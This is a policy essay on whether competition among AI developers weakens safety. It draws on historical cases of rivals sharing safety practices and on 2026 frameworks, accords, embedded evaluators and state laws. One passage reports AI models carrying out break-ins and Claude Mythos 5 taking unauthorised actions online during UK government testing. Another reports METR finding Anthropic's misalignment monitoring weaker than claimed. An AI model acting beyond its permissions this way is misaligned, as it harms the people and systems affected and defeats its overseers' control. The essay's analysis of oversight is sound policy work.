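Companies have also kept strong models away from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing some releases. This gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. A limited release can also suit a company that is short of computing power or wants to make its best model harder for rivals to copy.

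*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October after a critic, Nathan Calvin, accused the company of racing. Calvin cited deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weaker scaling policy, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei pointed to choices that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, such as delaying Mythos, blocking many biology questions, supporting California's safety law and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

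Mowshowitz accepts that these choices had downsides but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei's defence also shows how competition affects the company's reasoning. He believes a careful company is much better able to raise standards across the industry if it is at the frontier, so staying near the frontier is part of Anthropic's safety strategy. He may be right, but this reasoning makes almost any increase in speed look good for safety.

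Outsiders cannot easily judge how much AI companies spend on safety. OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2023 it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but Fortune reported a year later that the team never received it. The 20 percent that OpenAI now reports for monitoring is a share of a smaller total and goes to supervision rather than research.

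### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In October, three METR researchers reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

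The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

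If risk is low only because models' abilities are limited, it will not stay low as models improve. Anthropic says its analysis is limited because the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

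METR did not say that competition had weakened Anthropic's safeguards. The weaknesses may exist because safety methods are immature. In that case, a developer without rivals would have the same weaknesses but could wait longer before building stronger models.

Competition has, however, explicitly limited what Anthropic discloses. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping such methods secret may make the world safer by preventing other developers from speeding up, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check how fast Anthropic is progressing.

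### What would show that competition was the cause?

Nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would behave without rivals. As competition has intensified, the companies have also become larger, richer and better at building AI, so any of these changes might explain a drop in care about safety.

Incidents in summer 2026 allow a rough comparison between commercial and government testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its models to poor operational security, including a misconfigured test environment at an outside company, and to flaws in the models' behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute, a government body with no product to sell, had deliberately given the model internet access. Such incidents can therefore happen without commercial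 rivalry among testers, although rivalry may have affected how Anthropic trained the model.

Comparing different releases by the same company would give better evidence. If the company regularly tested its models for fewer days when a rival was close to releasing something similar, and the models were otherwise alike, competition would be the likely cause. Hill and Stein used much the same method to study protein research, but they had a public archive with thousands of structures. AI companies release far fewer models and don't consistently publish testing times.

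Internal records could settle individual cases. An email moving up a launch because of a rival's announcement, followed by a shorter test plan, would be strong evidence, and the Raine lawsuit might produce one. If Anthropic and Google spent longer on their own tests during OpenAI's pauses, that would suggest that pressure from OpenAI had been hurrying them. If their testing time didn't change, they may have been responding to other rivals, or competition may matter less than the companies say.

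## How have rivals come to share safety practices in the past?

Rivals sometimes adopt the same safety practices. In the twentieth century, such practices spread among nuclear powers, among electricity companies that feared for their shared reputation, among airlines that pooled reports of near misses, and among car makers that sold in the same strict market. Governments also agreed to ban poison gas and germ weapons, but some broke those agreements.

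### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across western Europe, some assigned to allied forces. Members of Congress who visited in 1960 found a lone American sentry guarding allied aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs. President Kennedy halted further deliveries until officials had plans to fit the weapons with locks, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. His order of June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, covered the weapons of both American and allied forces.

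These locks, called permissive action links, stop anyone without the right code from arming a weapon. They protect against a disturbed soldier, a commander who acts without orders, and a group or government that seizes a weapon. Some American officers resisted them because they feared a lock would fail in wartime, and the armed forces took until about 1976 to fit locks to all their short-range weapons.

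American officials wanted the Soviet Union to put locks on its nuclear weapons too, because a Soviet weapon fired without orders could also start a war. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. In 1971 the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet government, and Soviet engineers developed a similar system. How much the American information helped is unclear, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to want control over their generals.

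In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when states give rivals this kind of help. A state is safer if its rival's weapons can't go off by mistake, but helping may reveal secrets about its own weapons. Ding argues that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is. An official can explain the basic idea of a coded lock in a speech. More advanced locks sit deep inside the warhead, so explaining how to build one means discussing how the warhead works. Scientists on both sides then need to know and trust one another well enough to share what is useful without giving away the rest.

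American and Russian weapons scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 and worked together on the security of Russian weapons and materials in the 1990s. The United States cooperated less with China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the two countries began to cooperate on nuclear science, civil nuclear power and safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. But when China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about American warheads. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together soon afterwards, but stopped within a few years, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs.

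These cases fit Ding's argument, but there are few of them, and American politicians may have refused China for reasons unrelated to how well the scientists knew one another. The receiving state can also distrust the help it is offered. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan helicopters, detectors and training to protect its nuclear weapons, but no locks. American law was one obstacle, and Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons.

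In the 1970s, American experts helped French experts develop locks without explaining a design to them. The French described their own ideas, and the Americans told them only when an idea was wrong.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends that the US and Chinese governments discuss AI incident reporting and ways of managing risk rather than share technical methods, which could also make Chinese systems more capable. Even limited cooperation can break down. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

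### Power companies after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, later wrote that the event began almost exactly like the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (*TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*). The Davis-Besse crew found the problem after about 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. In March 1979 the crew there took more than two hours to stop the leak, and part of the reactor core melted.

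The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island threatened every nuclear company in the United States, because the public and the government might turn against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history based on more than a hundred interviews, takes its title from this problem. In December 1979 the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

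The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined INPO as a possible model for the oil industry in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report. At that time 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years, as follows:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. About a third work permanently for INPO, and the rest are on loan from other companies.
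2. The team grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 leads to a shutdown.
3. INPO removes the plant's name from any useful lessons and shares them with the whole industry.
4. Once a year, INPO's president reads out every plant's grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot.
5. The industry's insurer sees the grades and charges well-run plants less. A company that left INPO would probably lose its cover, and none had left.

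INPO's hardest early case was Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where operators slept on duty. INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there from December 1984, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to close in March 1987. INPO then criticised the company's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs. The company's president resigned in February 1988, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The Los Angeles Times reported that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million.

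Peer pressure alone had failed at Peach Bottom for more than two years, and the plant closed only when the regulator used its legal power. American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after INPO began, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists also doubt that inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial.

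The chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. After a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies adopted a safety code called Responsible Care. The spill commission says the code had some success because executives pressured one another. But in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared American companies and found that members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The code did not require outside inspections at the time, so a careless company could join and benefit from the code's reputation.

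INPO also had an advantage that many industries lack, because most American power companies were regional monopolies in 1979 and lost no customers by teaching each other how to run a reactor. Oil companies compete more directly, and the commission warned that they might refuse to let a rival's staff inspect their rigs for fear of losing trade secrets. It also said they would want assurance that working together on safety did not break competition law.

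### Near misses in the air

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain.

United had warned its own pilots, but other airlines heard nothing, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*. The pilots' association AOPA writes in *Secret is safe* that United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it did not know what to do with the information. United seems to have been willing to share its warning but had no good way to get it to TWA's pilots.

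The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run a new system from April 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in reports voluntarily. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the sender, publish the most useful reports and send urgent warnings to whoever can fix the problem. In return, the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations that people report promptly.

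Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the system now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has issued over 8,150 alerts. The reports also helped bring about the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during take-off and landing.

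Reports may have increased only because people have become more willing to write them, so nobody can tell from the totals whether flying has become more dangerous or how many crashes the reporting system has prevented. But railways, hospitals and other countries' aviation authorities have copied the system, so people who run dangerous operations evidently find it useful.

Airlines also follow common international standards. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets them under a 1944 treaty. The Soviet Union joined in 1970, during the Cold War. Since 1992 the FAA has checked whether foreign governments enforce these standards on their airlines. If a government fails, its airlines can't add new flights to the United States. A country can still ignore the standards at home, but its airlines may lose business abroad as a result.

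### The California effect

Strict rules can also spread when companies want to sell in the place that adopted those rules. California began regulating car exhaust in the 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Federal law let it set tighter limits than the rest of the country, and from 1977 let other states adopt California's limits. In 1990 Congress brought the national limits close to California's. The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995).

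Car makers could not afford to abandon such a large market, and building one clean design can be cheaper than building two. A company that has already paid for the clean design also has less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere, since the rule would make its competitors pay too.

*Global Policy Spillovers* (Ito, Sallee and Smith, 2026) measured how much a policy in one country can change products in another. In 2009 Japan began paying buyers of fuel-efficient cars roughly $700 to $1,500 each. The study compared Japanese companies' models sold in both Japan and the United States with those sold only in the United States. The subsidy improved the fuel economy of the affected models sold in the United States by 8.65 percent, about a third of the 25.2 percent improvement in Japan. Because Americans drive much more, most of the reduction in carbon dioxide occurred in the United States.

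This is strong evidence that companies carry improvements across borders, but the policy was a subsidy, and drivers like to save fuel. A safety feature that made a product slower or less useful might stay in the market that required it. The effect also seems narrower than the history of car exhausts suggests. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) used 1977–1994 figures on what each state's industry spent on pollution control and found that California had at most a minor influence on other states.

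Offshore drilling shows that safety practices used in one country may not spread to another. From 2004 to 2009, workers on oil and gas rigs died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European waters, according to the spill commission, even though many of the same companies worked in both. European regulators required each operator to show that it had a complete system for managing safety. American regulators did not, and the industry's main lobby group resisted the idea for years. A company can follow careful procedures on one rig and skip them on another, whereas a cleaner engine goes wherever the car goes.

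### Poison gas and germ weapons

In the Hague agreements of 1899 and 1907, the main European powers promised not to use poison or shells designed to spread poisonous gas. On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the French lines. German officials argued that the agreement on gas covered only shells. Britain used chlorine five months later, and by 1918 gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers.

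The ban on gas weapons failed even though everyone could see that Germany had used them. Germany hoped to break the stalemate in the trenches before its enemies could reply, and no authority could punish it. Once gas seemed useful, the other armies adopted it too instead of keeping to the ban.

A 1925 agreement again banned the use of gas, and Britain and Germany did not use it in battle against each other in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation was probably an important reason. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

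The broader 1972 treaty against germ weapons banned making and storing them as well as using them. But without inspections, it did not stop the secret Soviet programme behind the Sverdlovsk leak. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators later spent more than six years on a plan for inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said inspectors would miss determined cheats and might expose commercial secrets and research on defences against germ weapons.

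The chemical weapons treaty that took effect in 1997 has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. However, Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and investigators established this but could not stop it.

### What made the difference

| Practice | What prompted it | Would it cost a rival secrets or an advantage? | Who checked? | Penalty for refusing |
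|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear locks | Fear of unauthorised use | Only if experts shared the details | Nobody outside | None |
| Reactor inspections | Three Mile Island | Very little | INPO and the regulator | Loss of insurance |
| Near-miss reports | The 1974 TWA crash | No, because NASA removes names | NASA's analysts | None |
| Clean-car rules | Smog | Extra cost, but for every maker | Governments | Loss of a large market |
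| Poison gas ban | Fear of a new weapon | Yes, in war | Enemy soldiers saw its use | Retaliation |
| Germ-weapons ban | Fear of a new weapon | Yes, if a rival cheated | Nobody | Almost none |

Practices that mainly benefit the people who adopt them can spread without inspectors. A government that locks its weapons is safer from its own soldiers whether or not its enemy does the same, and a pilot who reports a mistake gains some protection from punishment. Rivals still have to find a way to share the knowledge without giving away secrets.

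Restraint is harder to spread when a rival can gain by cheating, because someone must then be able to detect the cheating and the penalty must outweigh the gain. Nuclear companies inspected by INPO faced both detection and adequate penalties, while chemical companies that signed Responsible Care faced less of each. Violations of the 1899 ban on poison gas were easy to detect, but the ban had no adequate penalty. The Biological Weapons Convention had no means of detecting violations.

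Competitors have a reason to pay for these checks themselves when they share the blame for each other's failures. Nuclear companies expected to suffer for one another's accidents, so each had a stake in how well the others ran their plants. By contrast, Germany's use of gas gave the British army a reason to acquire gas of its own, and did not make the British look careless.

The reactor inspections and the near-miss reports began only in response to the meltdown at Three Mile Island and a TWA crash that killed 92 people. In each case, another company had already had the same failure without serious harm, 18 months before Three Mile Island and six weeks before the TWA crash. Those near misses provided much of the necessary information, but people had not yet set up a way to share it. By contrast, Kennedy ordered the locks on nuclear weapons before anyone had fired one without permission.

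## Are safety practices spreading among AI developers?

Leading American developers copy some safety practices from one another within months. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had one by 2025. In autumn 2026 OpenAI followed Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But a copied practice can be weaker than the original, many developers adopt practices late or not at all, and the companies have not agreed on any limit on how fast they develop AI.

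### Safety frameworks since 2023

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic wrote the first one with advice from the group that became METR. OpenAI published a trial version of its own in December 2023. Google DeepMind published an outline on May 17, 2024, which it aimed to put into practice by early 2025.

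Four days later, the British and South Korean governments opened an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised there to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined them later. Each company would decide how much risk was too much. If it could not keep a model's risk below that limit, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

METR counted 12 companies with a safety framework in 2025. All 12 had made the Seoul promise, and nine published their frameworks only after the summit. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, within about a week of the Paris meeting. xAI's was a draft, which the company promised to finish within three months but took six to complete. The eight signatories without a framework included the French company Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI.

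Exceptions can spread in the same way as safeguards. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals six months after Anthropic adopted a similar one.

### Who is behind?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, received a D or D−. No company did better than a D on preparing for the extreme risks of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

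The widest gap in the experts' grades was between three American developers and everyone else. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, received grades similar to those of the three Chinese companies, even though only Meta and xAI had safety frameworks by then. Publishing a framework evidently did little to raise a company's grade if the rest of its practice was weak.

The index rewards voluntary policies and published information, which puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage because they rely more on government rules. These rules include tests that a public chatbot must pass before its launch, which mostly concern banned content. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also promised to set up safety teams, test their models and disclose more about those models. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia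 AI published a framework with danger thresholds, so the idea had reached China, though through a research institute rather than a company that the index graded.

The grades are a year old, so they do not cover the practices companies adopted in 2026. They also leave out Moonshot, which now makes the strongest open-weight model.

### From a petition to an accord

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on July 28, 2026, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face became public. It eventually drew 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories wanted American support for international tools to slow automated AI research, but they did not commit their companies to anything. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any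 company to slow down either. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later.

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its work, whatever its rivals did. He modeled this on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. His other proposals, such as limits on speed, depended on agreement among companies and help from governments, and the essay did not bind Anthropic to any particular pace.

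The heads of rival companies replied within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*:

- **Elon Musk of SpaceX** wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and promised nothing specific.
- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** agreed at 12:30 p.m. that companies needed to pace the frontier. He also said OpenAI would bring in evaluators, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports.
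- **Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind,** wrote in the evening that the direction was right but the details needed work. He made no commitment.

On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the signatories said frontier developers should have:

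1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

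The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They did not agree to limit how fast they develop AI, and they face no legal penalty if they break the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

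The accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will only "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, before anyone has examined a model.

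### Anthropic's waiting period

Three days before that meeting, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would go much further than the accord. Stanton (2026) summarises the proposal in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and host embedded evaluators. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models and could stop a release or a training run. The law would also limit how far AI can speed up its own improvement and how fast the whole industry advances.

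For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though he says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely dangerous system.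 Six 14-day waits would add 84 days to that process, while waits of the length Amodei recommends would add 360 to 540 days.

The training delay is a larger sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long could easily knock a company out of first place. But only people inside Anthropic know whether the company would have been ready to start training in November.

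### How closely did OpenAI copy Anthropic's evaluators?

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, about a month after Amodei's pledge. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
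|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Like an employee's, with a workspace, company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, records and staff, for four agreed questions |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions | Two public reports |
| Removing information | Anthropic can remove information that is not public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
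| Right to explain | METR can say that Anthropic removed material and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo can say how removals affect its conclusions |

The entries for METR come from METR's own account, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Those for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

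OpenAI's version is weaker mainly because it limits what evaluators can learn from its staff. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, and must involve the company before a serious conversation with anyone else. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

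Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Interviews and messages matter because they can reveal problems outsiders would not think to look for. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

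OpenAI has three other arrangements with outside organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise of September 12.

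OpenAI's programme is broader than Anthropic's in one respect, because several organisations with different skills are examining it under published terms. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish than it gives METR.

Even the original arrangement has serious limits. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's study of the company's research speed, readers knew only because METR had the right to tell them. METR could also disagree with the company publicly. Amodei's description of the role includes checking, reporting and assessing, but not the power to stop a training run.

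The accord requires even less than OpenAI's programme. Signatories must hire an auditor or evaluator, but they have not promised any particular level of access. The commitment therefore weakened as it spread from Anthropic, which pledged employee-like access, to OpenAI, which limited access to agreed topics, and to the other four signatories, which promised only to hire an auditor or evaluator.

### What the law adds

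Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million.

Under SB 53, a company still decides what its framework contains, and it can change the framework if it publishes its reasons. In February 2026, with the law already in force, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its promise to pause. The law makes it harder for a company to have no framework or to ignore the one it has, but it does not stop the company from weakening it.

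New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers of the same size only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law of July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits start in 2028. The companies that signed the accord have promised to hire auditors sooner, but until 2028 they can abandon that promise without breaking Illinois law.

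The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

State requirements may not last. In March 2026 the White House proposed that federal law override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress agreed without setting similar federal duties, frameworks and audits could become voluntary again in the United States. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and say AI rules are a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any it passes.

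### Does coordination protect the leaders?

When Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down first, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the plan was a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The worry has some basis, since a rule with a fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $5 million audit would take 1 percent of a company's annual revenue if it earned $500 million, but 0.01 percent if it earned $50 billion.

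Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California did with its revenue threshold. According to an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for companies that are not at the frontier. A speed limit could even help such companies if it applied only to the most advanced models, because the leaders would have to wait while others caught up. But a limit that slowed every developer by the same proportion would preserve the current ranking.

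Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not police itself, an objection that exemptions do not address. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Amodei partly concedes the point in his second essay, where he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution because a single company that breaks ranks can endanger the public. Leading companies' support for rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules are good, but it is not a reason to reject them if public officials write and enforce them.

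### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. An agreement among AI developers to delay better models could fall under that ban, even if its purpose were safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that competitors cannot justify a restriction on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

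Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Both can be right, because they may be referring to different measures. A company can invite evaluators or postpone its own training without an agreement with anyone. A shared safety test is also easier to defend under competition law than an agreement to limit the pace of development, since companies that use the same test can still compete on price, quality and timing.

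A speed limit agreed among companies is the measure most likely to require Congress to grant an exemption. Congress could also set the limit by law, so the companies wouldn't need a private deal. The accord provides neither an exemption nor a legal limit.

### Do pledges survive when they become expensive?

Critics of voluntary promises can point to Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause and to the narrower access OpenAI gave its evaluators. Anthropic's 14-day wait suggests the same problem, since its chief executive recommends a much longer wait for everyone.

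Some companies have slowed down out of caution. OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic accepted a delay of at least six weeks. But OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and Anthropic set the length of its own delay. These cases show that companies will accept delays of weeks, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if caution meant falling a year behind.

Governments can also weaken rules that become expensive for industry. A draft presidential order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing it after investors and others, including Sacks, objected. The order he signed gives the government 30 days.

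### Imitation, incidents or the threat of law?

Amodei attributes the spread of safety practices to imitation. In the race to the top, a careful company publishes safety methods that others can use, and its reputation attracts people its rivals also want to hire. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that when a company takes the lead in order to influence its rivals, it speeds up the whole field.

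This account comes from someone whose company depends on the strategy, and he does not name the practices or the rivals. The dates when developers adopted safety practices provide a rough independent test of his account.

The first three safety frameworks appeared within eight months, with no major accident or legal requirement to prompt them. That looks like imitation, although the British government had also asked companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. Imitation explains the later frameworks less well. Meta could have copied Anthropic's framework at any time in the 17 months before February 2025, but like Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, it published its own only when the deadline it had accepted in Seoul arrived.

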